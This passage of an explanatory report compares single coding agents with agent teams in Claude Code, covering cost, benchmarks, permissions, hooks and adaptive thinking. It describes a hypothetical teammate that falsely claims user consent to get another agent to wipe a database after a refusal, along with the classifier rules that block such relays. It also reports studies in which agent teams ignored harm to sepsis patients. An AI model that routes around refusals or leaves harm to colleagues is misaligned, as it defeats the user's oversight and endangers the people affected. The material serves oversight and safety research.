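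| Kurtzer | One task, OpenAI's Codex | 11 days | About 139,000 | Starts Rocky Linux 10 |

The compiler by Huang and colleagues cost $44.38 in tokens, about 1/450 of what Carlini's cost. Their agents worked in a hierarchy, with managers dividing the work and reviewing the results. The compiler passed all 220 cases in one C test suite and 93 of 100 Csmith programs. The other seven timed out, as they also did under Clang. However, Huang and colleagues do not report trying to build Linux, the task that tested the limits of Carlini's agents.

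Carlini's agents had struggled with the assembler and linker, but Monperrus's worked reliably enough to build the whole system. However, his compiler handles only a small dialect of C. He also shows how to check a compiler without using GCC as a reference. While the old tools were still available, the agent compared its results with theirs. Afterwards, it had the new compiler compile its own source code twice in succession and checked that the two results were identical. Carlini's agents could not have used this second check, because their C compiler was written in Rust.

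Kurtzer's kernel cost about $8,000 in API fees, according to Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026), which presents Carlini's compiler as the project's point of reference. Kurtzer used one agent but gave it much more human direction, setting the design and acceptance tests and interpreting failures himself. By late 2026, one agent directed by an expert could produce a system about as large as the one Carlini's 16 agents had built in February.

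The contest *js262 faceoff*, in which models built software for running JavaScript, compares ways to organise the work more directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.9% in the standard set-up and 92.8% in one that ran work in parallel. The parallel run used a quarter as many output tokens, but it was also set to maximum effort, so parallel work may not account for the whole improvement.

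## When does a team beat a single agent, and at what price?

Anthropic recommends agent teams for independent, read-heavy work, and advises newcomers to start with a code review, research on a software library or a bug investigation. It recommends a single session or subagents for steps that must happen in order, edits to the same file or work with many dependencies. It says most jobs need three to five teammates with five or six tasks each, so fifteen independent tasks would call for three teammates. Each task should produce something definite, such as a function or a test file. Much smaller tasks take more effort to coordinate than to do, while a teammate on a much larger task can work in the wrong direction for a long time before anyone checks.

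Anthropic's guide gives no measurements to support these numbers. Controlled studies since late 2025 mostly support the advice about which work to divide. They also show that a team usually costs several times as much as one agent, and that one agent with the same budget usually does about as well.

### What a team costs

As of August 2026, Anthropic estimates in its cost documentation that a team uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the teammates work in plan mode, where each must read the code and write a plan before it can edit anything. Anthropic doesn't give the team size or the kind of task behind this figure, so it is more a rough guide to scale than a rate for budgeting. For other teams, Anthropic says only that usage grows with the number of teammates and how long each one runs. Large companies spend about $13 per developer on an average day of using Claude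 Code. At seven times that rate, a day spent entirely in plan-mode teams would cost around $90.

Teams use extra tokens partly because each teammate loads the project's instructions and reads code for itself. The prompt cache also expires sooner for teammates. On a subscription, the main conversation normally stays in the cache for an hour, but a teammate's conversation stays for only five minutes by default if it runs inside the lead's program. If such a teammate has 100,000 tokens of context and waits ten minutes for its next task, its next request costs about 50 cents to process at Opus 4.6 prices, instead of 5. Users can extend the period to an hour, but storage then costs more.

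Anthropic suggests keeping teams small, shutting down teammates that have finished and running teammates on Sonnet, which costs less than Opus.

### How much time can a team save?

Suppose a job takes one agent 10 hours, and 2 of those hours, spent designing the program and joining its parts, cannot be divided. If *n* teammates share the other 8 hours equally, the job takes 2 + 8/*n* hours. Four teammates need 4 hours and eight need 3. No number of teammates can finish in under 2 hours, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

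Coordination makes the result worse. Suppose the lead spends 15 minutes per teammate on briefings, messages and combining the work, and each teammate spends half an hour reading code that the lead has already read. The job now takes 2.5 + 8/*n* + *n*/4 hours. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the costs interact:

| Teammates | Hours without overhead | Hours with overhead | Total hours worked by all agents |
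|---|---|---|---|
| None (one agent) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 13 |
| 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 7 | 22 |

The fastest team in this example has six members, but it beats the team of four by only ten minutes. Eight teammates finish no sooner than four, and sixteen take as long as two. The total work, a rough guide to token use, rises with every added teammate. The overhead could also grow faster than the table assumes, because any teammate can message any other, and the number of possible pairs rises from 6 with four teammates to 28 with eight.

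*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents building applications. Token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. The user pays for the total, which kept growing as agents were added, so smaller teams still cost less.

### One agent with the same budget

A team that spends four times as much as one agent ought to do better, so researchers have to give the single agent the same budget to find out whether the team itself helps.

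In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. They allowed a single agent as many steps as a whole team had in total. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest Anthropic model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real problems reported in open-source software, a single agent solved 52.2% of the tasks. The team design closest to Claude Code's, with a lead and direct messages between the other agents, solved 51.1%. Teams whose agents had no contact with each other solved 44.4%.

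Each of the eight models attempted only 20 of these tasks per design, so the 1.1-point gap amounts to about two fixes in 160 attempts. The team with a lead did no better than one agent, but the test was too small to show that it did worse. The agents without contact made about 12 fewer fixes, which is a clearer difference.

The type of work mattered far more on other benchmarks. In financial analysis, a team with a lead scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%. One agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at its operations and the news. In a planning game based on Minecraft, the same team design scored 28.2% and a single agent 56.8%. Making an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the agents wasted effort by splitting those steps among themselves. This result is good evidence for Anthropic's warning about sequential work.

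Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. But their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results they had not used to fit it, so this threshold is a rough guide at best.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts, using the same number of thinking tokens for each. Single agents matched or beat the teams across three model families. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that a summary cannot contain more information about a source than the source itself. An agent that relies on another's summary may therefore miss something that a single agent reading everything would see. The experiment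 did not involve code, where an agent can usually go back and read the file.

One coding study found a small advantage for teams at equal computing time. *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that the team passed 48.25% of tests and the single agent passed 45.80%. Neither completed any of the 520 attempts in full.

### What a larger budget buys

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tracked scores against time and cost. They mainly tested subagents in OpenAI's Codex, so their results do not cover the shared task list or mailboxes of Claude Code's agent teams.

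On ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy that it can run but whose code it cannot see. Across 30 random tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone passed 76.2% of the hidden tests at an average cost of $5.69. With subagents it passed 77.4% for $18.32 and took just as long. The tests could not pass until the main agent had written the file that joined the modules into one program, and it wrote that file later when it used subagents.

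On NL2Repo, where the agent builds a Python library from a written description, subagents raised the score from 67.7% to 70.6% and cut the time from 27 minutes to 19. They also raised the cost from $3.02 to $11.56. After each had spent $3, the single agent was at 67.1% and the group with subagents was at 31.5%.

Two runs of the same set-up differed by about 7 points on a typical ProgramBench task, so a user would rarely notice gains this small on one job. Subagents helped more on hard tasks, largely because a single agent stopped too soon. On one database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passed, but it reached 77% with subagents. A single agent reached 75% when Lyu and colleagues added an instruction to explore every command and option of the original program before writing code.

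They repeated this comparison on 16 hard tasks with three generations of the model:

| Model | Score of one agent | Gain from subagents | Added cost of subagents | Gain from the instruction | Added cost of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 275% | 6.7 points | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 291% | 0.8 points | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | 176% | −1.5 points | −9% |

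GPT-6.1 Sol worked much longer before stopping, so subagents had less to add. This suggests that part of the benefit of a team is persistence, and that newer models increasingly persist on their own.

A smaller test in Claude Code gave similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised Claude Opus 5.5's average from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Nearly all the gain came from three hard tasks, whose scores rose by 12.6 to 18.6 points. On ten NL2Repo tasks, subagents did not help. Lyu and colleagues ran each set-up only once per task, but the large gains on hard tasks make parallel work worth considering even when a single agent's average is already high.

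Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found larger gains for teams on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. They built their own harness and did not equalise spending. Their teams cost three to seven times as much as one agent and usually took longer. When the lead waited for its workers, a job took about 3.5 times as long. Letting the lead keep working saved time but, without detailed instructions, lowered the score by about 6 points. The lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did, a fault Anthropic also warns users about in Claude's team leads.

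In these experiments the gains were largest on easy tasks, the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues found. Different effort settings may explain this. Samway and colleagues used medium effort, while Lyu and colleagues used a much higher setting for their main comparison. At medium effort, the single agent made only about 20 tool calls per task, so it probably left work unfinished even on easy programs.

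Samway and colleagues also tested which part of the job to hand over. When workers only explored the program and planned, and the lead wrote and checked all the code, the team did as well as one that shared every stage, at half the cost. This supports Anthropic's advice to use teams for reading and research. But the result depended on how much the agents had to discover. On Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the project's layout in advance, having workers write code was more useful. None of these studies measured code review, so Anthropic's recommendation to use teams for it rests on its argument that a single reviewer tends to focus on one type of problem at a time.

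In the same experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol also led workers running on the much cheaper Luna model. Using the Luna workers as planners captured 47.5% of the gain from an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the added cost, but when they wrote code, the team did worse than Sol alone. Lyu and colleagues also got lower scores with Luna subagents than with one Sol agent. By analogy, Sonnet teammates are probably a good choice for exploring a codebase and a riskier one for writing difficult parts of it, although neither study tested Sonnet in that role.

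Samway and colleagues found that adding workers beyond four did not help with coding or checking, which fits Anthropic's suggestion of three to five. Planning kept improving as teams grew. One team of 17 agents, most of them cheap, came within 1.4 points of a five-agent team of strong models at 70% lower cost. A small team is a sensible default for writing code, but research teams need not be that small.

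### Why shared code is hard to divide

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested the kind of work that Anthropic advises against giving to a team. In each of 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries, two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents could message each other while working in separate copies of the code, which the researchers then merged.

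Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features itself. Khatua and colleagues did not equalise tokens, and they limited each agent to 100 actions, so a pair had more actions available than the single agent. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

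The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating, which reduced editing conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

Claude Code's agent teams have some advantages over these pairs. A lead can settle shared details in the starting prompts, and teammates can read one another's changes because they work in the same folder. The models in CooperBench are also more than a year old, but a newer model had a similar problem in an extra test by Lyu and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the core of a Lua interpreter and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent built that connection. The missing connection accounted for 69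 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, had Claude Code's agent teams build 28 Python projects, using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of Claude. They compared the teams with a single agent that used the same model in a different harness, OpenHands. On the 18 larger projects, the teams passed 16.3% of tests and the single agent passed 20.1%. The teams took 11 minutes and cost $0.38, while the single agent took 46 minutes and cost $1.03. On the ten smaller projects, the teams were also faster and slightly cheaper, but they passed 54.1% of tests, compared with 56.8% for the single agent.

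The team cost a third as much as the single agent, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's sevenfold estimate. The results for individual projects suggest that the cost was low because many team runs failed completely. On TinyDB, a small database, the reported average and spread imply that two of the three team runs passed no tests and the third passed 202 of 204. The single agent passed 110 on average. Five other projects also had two complete failures in three runs, so the team's low average reflects unreliable runs more than consistently poor code. Anthropic designed Claude Code for its own models, so GPT-5-mini may have worked poorly in it, and the results are weak evidence about a team of Claudes.

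Yang and colleagues' own system, Co-Coder, shows what a better division of work can achieve. It maps which files depend on each other before assigning them, and it chooses the division with the lowest value of

*T* = *W* + *αC*

Here *W* is the time taken by the longest chain of work that must happen in order, including each agent's queue. *C* measures the dependencies between files that belong to different agents, and *α* is the weight given to them. Splitting a project among more agents tends to reduce *W* but increase *C*. Co-Coder therefore gives closely linked files to the same agent and starts each file only when those it depends on are ready.

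Co-Coder, using the same model and harness as the single agent, passed 34.1% of tests on the larger projects in 22 minutes for $0.67. It passed more tests than the single agent and was faster and cheaper, so a team doesn't have to cost more. The gains tended to be largest on projects with the most connections between files, where dividing the work carelessly does the most damage. Carlini's compiler agents had also needed a better way to divide the work of getting Linux to compile before all sixteen were useful.

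Claude Code does not make such a map when it forms a team, so the lead or the user has to find the boundaries. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes /batch, a built-in command for large changes. It splits the work among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which works in its own copy of the project and proposes its changes separately for review.

### Do rival theories find the real bug?

Anthropic suggests having teammates debate rival theories of a bug to avoid anchoring, where the first theory an investigator explores biases the rest of its investigation. Its guide does not compare how often teams find the right cause with and without a debate, so evidence has to come from other studies.

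There is some evidence that single agents settle too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on hard tasks, and in every one it stopped right after one of its own checks passed. In a longer test with GPT-6.1 Sol, a session that had stopped making progress spent its next hour on the one open item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed only the same tests. New sessions that started from the same code searched more widely and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. This is consistent with anchoring, but the remedy was to start a new session, without any debate between agents.

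The closest evidence on debate is less encouraging. Kim and colleagues tested a design in which agents discussed a problem in rounds until they reached a consensus. It solved 49.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 52.2% for a single agent, though it did somewhat better than a single agent at web research. The study didn't directly test Anthropic's method, because the agents worked towards agreement instead of defending assigned theories, and the benchmark counted working fixes, not correct diagnoses.

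A debate also works only if the agents take in what the others tell them. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed collaborations and attributed 42% to agents that ignored work their partner had clearly described. Newer models may be better at this, but the finding is a reason to doubt that more discussion automatically leads to a better diagnosis.

A fair test would plant known bugs in several programs and give equal token budgets to five agents debating, five agents working separately, and one agent told to examine five theories. The evidence is stronger for fresh conversations than for debate, so a user with a puzzling bug could reasonably start with one subagent per theory and have the main agent compare their findings.

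## Who checks the work of a team?

A person working with one Claude Code session can follow most of what it does. Few people could keep up with five teammates working at once, so permission rules, automatic filters, scripts and other agents do much of the checking. Most of these controls stop agents from doing things the user would not allow, and fewer check whether the finished program is correct.

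### Permissions

A permission mode determines which actions Claude may take without asking. According to Anthropic, teammates start in the lead's mode unless that mode is dontAsk. The user can't choose a different mode for a teammate in advance but can change it once the teammate is running. If the user starts the lead with the --dangerously-skip-permissions flag, every teammate also works without asking. Carlini used this flag for his compiler agents, which ran inside containers.

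When a teammate needs permission, its request appears in the lead's session, where the user has to answer it. On 18 April, Anthropic fixed a crash in this dialog when a teammate asked to use a tool, according to its *Changelog*. Several teammates can produce a lot of requests, so Anthropic suggests approving common operations before starting the teammates. The user can press Escape while reading a teammate's conversation to interrupt its current turn, or press x on a teammate selected in the panel to stop it.

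People become careless when they get many permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agent team sends all its requests to one person, who will probably reach 50 prompts sooner than someone supervising a single agent.

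In auto mode, an automatic classifier checks each action, so the user no longer has to approve every one. It blocked 89% of the commands in the same experiment. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so teammates started from such a session use it too. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

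The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but both comparisons favour the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier looks for destructive or unauthorised actions, so it will let through an ordinary edit that gets a calculation wrong.

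### Plans that nobody reviews

When Anthropic released agent teams, a user could limit a teammate to read-only access to the project until the lead approved its plan. Osmani described the procedure on release day. If the lead rejected the plan, the teammate revised it and tried again. The user could give the lead criteria, such as rejecting any plan that changed the structure of the database.

By October 2026, the lead no longer reviewed teammates' plans. According to Anthropic's current guide, a teammate plans first if Claude starts it while the lead is in plan mode. The teammate sends its finished plan to the lead's session, where Claude Code approves it immediately without separately prompting the user. The teammate then leaves plan mode and starts work, but its edits and commands are still subject to the usual permission rules.

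The planning stage still makes a teammate read the code before changing it, but it no longer catches a bad plan. According to Anthropic, people using Claude Code in the ordinary way reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that human attention does the most good when it is spent on plans. The February procedure relied on another Claude, which may have been more lenient than a person but at least applied the user's criteria. The guide does not explain the change.

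A user who wants a real review can make the plan a separate task. The teammate only writes the plan, and the user reads it before having the lead create the implementation task.

### Messages that claim authority

Teammates write to each other's mailboxes without going through the user, so one agent could try to use another to get around a refusal. Suppose the teammate working on a shop's server asks to wipe the database and the user says no. It might then ask the teammate working on tests to do it, falsely claiming that the user has agreed.

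The message would still be labeled as coming from another Claude. Under Anthropic's rules, a teammate may not approve a permission prompt, consent on the user's behalf, or pass a forbidden action to another teammate. In auto mode, the classifier enforces this by treating any approval that another agent reports as unconfirmed. It also reviews every message before delivery, including formal ones such as shutdown requests, and stops those it blocks from reaching the recipient.

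These checks concern authority. If the server teammate tells the interface teammate that prices are in dollars when they are in cents, the message breaks no rule and should go through.

### Hooks that refuse unfinished work

A hook is a script that the user writes and Claude Code runs at a set moment. Three kinds apply to teams. TaskCreated runs when an agent adds a task to the shared list, TaskCompleted when a task is about to close, and TeammateIdle when a teammate is about to stop. Each script can block that step by ending with an exit code, the number a program returns to report how it finished, of 2. Claude Code then sends the script's error message to the agent as feedback.

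Anthropic's example TaskCompleted hook runs npm test, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. If a test fails, the task stays open and the agent gets a message to fix the failing tests first. The hook also runs if a teammate ends its turn with a task still in progress, so the tests run even if the teammate forgets to update the task list. Other example hooks reject a new task whose title lacks a ticket number, and keep a teammate working if the file it was supposed to build is missing.

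A hook runs automatically, whereas an instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it. But when teammates share a folder, a hook that runs every test can fail one teammate's task because of another's unfinished work. For example, the server teammate may finish its part while the interface teammate's page is half written. The page would make the tests fail, and the hook would direct the server teammate to fix code that belongs to the interface teammate. Claude Code gives the script the task's title and, usually, the teammate's name, so a user can have it run only the relevant tests, but then a second check has to test the whole program at the end.

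### When every agent assumes it is someone else's job

Teams of agents tend to skip testing the whole program. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams behaved less ethically than single models. In a follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tried to correct it.

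In their main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but every missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14 people. Reaching the 95% target meant catching 27 cases, which would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between saving patients and saving money. The researchers used a single agent's choice as their standard.

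The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five models, usually with about 30 runs of each set-up. With Opus 4.6, the team's program missed roughly ten more sepsis patients out of 28 than the single agent's program did, a gap of about 35 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 59 with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

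A second task reversed the pattern. The agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles and had to weigh misinformation against the number of views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A better model does not reliably close the gap, and a team's good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. A programmer who saw the harm might ignore it, explain it away or leave it to a colleague, because it was outside the programmer's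 assigned part.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 3.9 points. This is good evidence for their explanation but not proof of cause, because they observed the behaviours and did not manipulate them. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12.4 to 10.4 points, so something else must explain most of that gap.

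They then tried changes to make the teams safer. The table shows how many points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, with a single agent for comparison.

| Change | Sepsis, five models | Sepsis, Opus 4.6 | News, five models | News, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | −2.8 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 37.6 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
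| Lead and specification together | 31.8 | 36.1 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| One agent, no team | 24.1 | 34.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any file. Before dividing the work, the manager wrote the specification, which set out what the whole program had to do to be safe. Srinivasan and colleagues found that using both was the most reliable remedy, but with Opus 4.6 this closed only about a third of the gap on the news task.

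Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. The researchers had programmers review each other's parts, gave each programmer a dedicated reviewer, and had the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety didn't close the gap either, and neither did having them report concerns to the manager. Making everyone responsible doesn't solve the original problem, because each agent can still expect another to act.

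Srinivasan and colleagues tested agents in magelab, a harness they built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for writing agents, rather than in Claude Code's agent teams. Their agents shared a folder, as Claude Code teammates do, but in the ordinary team the programmers could not message each other and the manager could not edit files. The group chat brings the design closer to Claude Code, but it barely helped Opus 4.6 on either task, so messaging alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Both tasks also forced a choice between two goals, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about ordinary programming. A similar lapse can occur without such a conflict, as when GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents built the libraries of a Lua interpreter but left two of the libraries unconnected to its core.

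Both remedies are easy to copy in Claude Code. The user can ask the lead, before creating any tasks, to write down what the finished program must do and to make one teammate responsible for the whole program. That teammate needs to be able to edit every file, which conflicts with Anthropic's advice to give each teammate separate files. Making its task depend on all the others would avoid overwriting.

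### Software that nobody has verified

Carlini ended his account of the compiler by warning that when agents work alone, passing tests can make a project look finished, though it rarely is. A person who works alongside Claude can catch errors as they happen. Carlini used to work in penetration testing, attacking companies' products to find their weaknesses, and he worried about programmers releasing software "they've never personally verified".

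His own answer was better tests, but the compiler shows their limits. Although it did well on its test suites, Regehr's random programs still exposed basic errors. Tests are much stronger evidence of correctness when the agents have not already worked to pass them.

Anthropic also offers a service, described in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, that sends a team of agents to look for bugs in each proposed change, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. The share of Anthropic's own changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using it. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25.

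The low error rate shows that the reviewers raise few false alarms, but not how many bugs they miss. Review had weak results in *Aligning AI Teams*, but the reviewers there approved each part separately, while Code Review examines a complete change, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Still, a complete change can be only one part of what a team is building.

Code Review cannot approve a change, so a person still has to, but that person need not have read all the code. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Claude checks style, bugs and tests, and people review the parts that need expert knowledge. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* reserves human review for regulated and critical code. This is a reasonable use of limited attention, but it leaves all other code in the situation Carlini was worried about. It also depends on someone recognising which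 code is critical, and in the sepsis experiment the dangerous decision was in a small classifier that nine agents had treated as routine.

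## How does Claude decide how much to think?

Whether a Claude session runs alone or in a team, some steps need careful reasoning and many don't. With adaptive thinking, the model decides which steps need it, guided by an effort level. Previously, developers set a fixed thinking budget.

### One budget for every step

Under the older method, the developer turns on extended thinking and sets a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens. The budget must normally be smaller than max_tokens, which limits the whole response, to leave room for the answer.

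Anthropic now calls the thinking budget a target rather than a strict cap, and Claude may stop thinking well before reaching it. Only max_tokens is a firm limit.

Anthropic suggests starting with a thinking budget near the minimum for simple tasks and 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones. A coding agent does both kinds of work in one session, so a developer might want to change the budget between steps. But each change invalidates the prompt cache, and Anthropic then has to process the conversation again at a higher price, so in practice the developer has to keep one budget for the whole session.

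A fixed budget also restricts when Claude can think. Claude thinks before it starts on each new user message, even a trivial one, but it doesn't automatically think again between tool calls. On Opus 4.5, developers had to request thinking between tool calls as a beta feature. Opus 4.6 cannot do it with a fixed budget, so an agent in this mode does its extended thinking before it opens any files.

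### What adaptive thinking changes

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model evaluates how complex each request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. A request is one exchange between the harness and the model, so a single task can involve dozens of these decisions. When fixing failing tests in auth.ts, for example, Claude might run the tests without thinking, think at length after seeing the failures and the code, and then report the result without thinking again.

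Thinking between tool calls is automatic with adaptive thinking. For agents on Opus 4.6, that may matter more than being able to vary how long they think, because a coding agent learns most of what it needs from files and test results.

Anthropic reports that Claude usually does most of its reasoning in the first request after a new user message. Later requests that only process tool results can involve no thinking, even at the highest effort levels, and thinking per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows. Most requests in a long coding session come late and process tool results, so they may get little thinking. This can be efficient because the plan already exists by then, but the hardest problem may not appear until the two-hundredth tool call.

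Developers can use prompts to influence how much Claude thinks. They can add a standing instruction to save thinking for problems with several steps, or ask for careful thought in a single message. The exact wording matters, and prompting doesn't always work. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, telling the newer Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking.

### The old request and the new one

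To move a program from a fixed budget to adaptive thinking, a developer changes a few lines in each request. Anthropic's example for Claude Sonnet 4.6 amounts to this:

| Setting | Fixed budget | Adaptive thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking type | enabled | adaptive |
| Thinking budget | 10,000 tokens | None |
| Effort | Not set | high |
| Limit on the whole response | 16,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |

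The thinking type controls whether Claude may think before it answers. Effort controls how hard Claude works on everything it produces, including how often and how deeply it thinks in adaptive mode. High is the default on this model, so omitting the effort setting has the same result as setting it to high. Effort still matters when thinking is off, because it also affects the answer and the tool calls.

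### Three steps under each method

Suppose a user asks an agent, in one session, to rename a variable, then add a missing check to a function that reads dates, and then find the cause of a crash that happens once in a thousand runs. The table shows invented numbers of thinking tokens, assuming the crash needs 20,000.

| Step | Budget of 8,000 | Budget of 20,000 | Adaptive thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
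| Rename the variable | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Add the check | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Find the crash | 8,000 (too few) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 11,500 | 23,500 | 23,000 |
| Cost at $25 per million | $0.29 | $0.59 | $0.58 |

The smaller budget is the cheapest, but it leaves the crash unsolved. The larger one does almost as well as adaptive thinking, because Claude can stop early on the easy steps. But to choose it, the developer would have had to know in advance how hard the crash was. Anthropic's advice to start with a small budget on simple tasks also suggests that a larger budget can make the model think longer about easy steps, which the table doesn't account for.

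In this example, adaptive thinking saves very little on the easy steps. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict the hardest one. But Claude has to recognise that the crash is hard. If it settled on the first plausible explanation after 1,000 tokens, adaptive thinking would cost only 10 cents but would also leave the crash unsolved.

The two methods would differ more on Opus 4.6 if the user had put all three jobs in one message. With a fixed budget, the model would do all its extended thinking before the first tool call, when its only information about the crash was the user's description.

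### What an effort level does

Anthropic's *Effort* defines the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Choosing medium effort influences how many tokens Claude tends to use, but two requests at that level can still use very different amounts.

The effort signal applies to everything the model writes, including its tool calls. At lower effort, Claude tends to combine several operations into one call, make fewer calls overall, start work without announcing a plan, and confirm the result briefly. At higher effort, it may make more calls, explain its plan first, describe its changes in detail, and put more comments in the code. Effort can therefore affect how much information the model gathers as well as how long it reasons. For example, an agent that opens one file at low effort might open five at high effort and find a bug in one of the others.

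On newer models, effort has less influence on the visible text. It barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies, and lowering it doesn't reliably shorten Opus 5's. Anthropic advises developers to ask for shorter replies in the prompt instead.

There are now five levels:

| Level | Thinking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As little as possible, and none on simple tasks | Simple jobs and subagents |
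| Medium | Moderate, sometimes none on simple questions | Agent work that must balance quality, speed and cost |
| High | On most requests that benefit from it | Complex reasoning and difficult code |
| Xhigh | More often and deeper than at high | Coding tasks of more than 30 minutes that may use millions of tokens |
| Max | Most often and deepest, with no limit on length | Problems where cost doesn't matter |

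None of these levels guarantees that Claude will think on every request. In July 2026, Anthropic still wrote that Claude "always" thinks at xhigh and max, and "almost always" at high. For Opus 4.6, AWS says Claude "always" thinks at high effort in a table, but "almost always" in the text above it. Anthropic's current, softer wording may reflect newer models or a correction to the old description. Either way, developers can no longer count on max to make Claude think about every step.

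The same effort level can also mean different amounts of work on different models. Opus 4.7 follows low and medium effort more strictly than Opus 4.6, and at those levels it limits itself to what the user asked for. Anthropic calibrated Sonnet 5.5's levels differently from Sonnet 5's. Anthropic advises developers to retest several levels whenever they change models.

### From an extra setting to the main control

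Anthropic introduced the effort parameter in beta with Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The choices were low, medium and high, as shown in *Anthropic Effort Parameter*, a guide for LiteLLM, which is software that connects programs to many companies' models. On Opus 4.5, effort shaped the overall response while the thinking budget set the depth of reasoning, so developers used both.

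Opus 4.6 added the max effort level and made effort the main control of thinking. Fixed thinking budgets still worked on that model, but Anthropic deprecated them. It removed them on 16 April 2026 with Opus 4.7, which rejects any request that contains one.

Opus 4.7 also introduced the xhigh level, and Claude Code made it the default for that model, as Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) explains.

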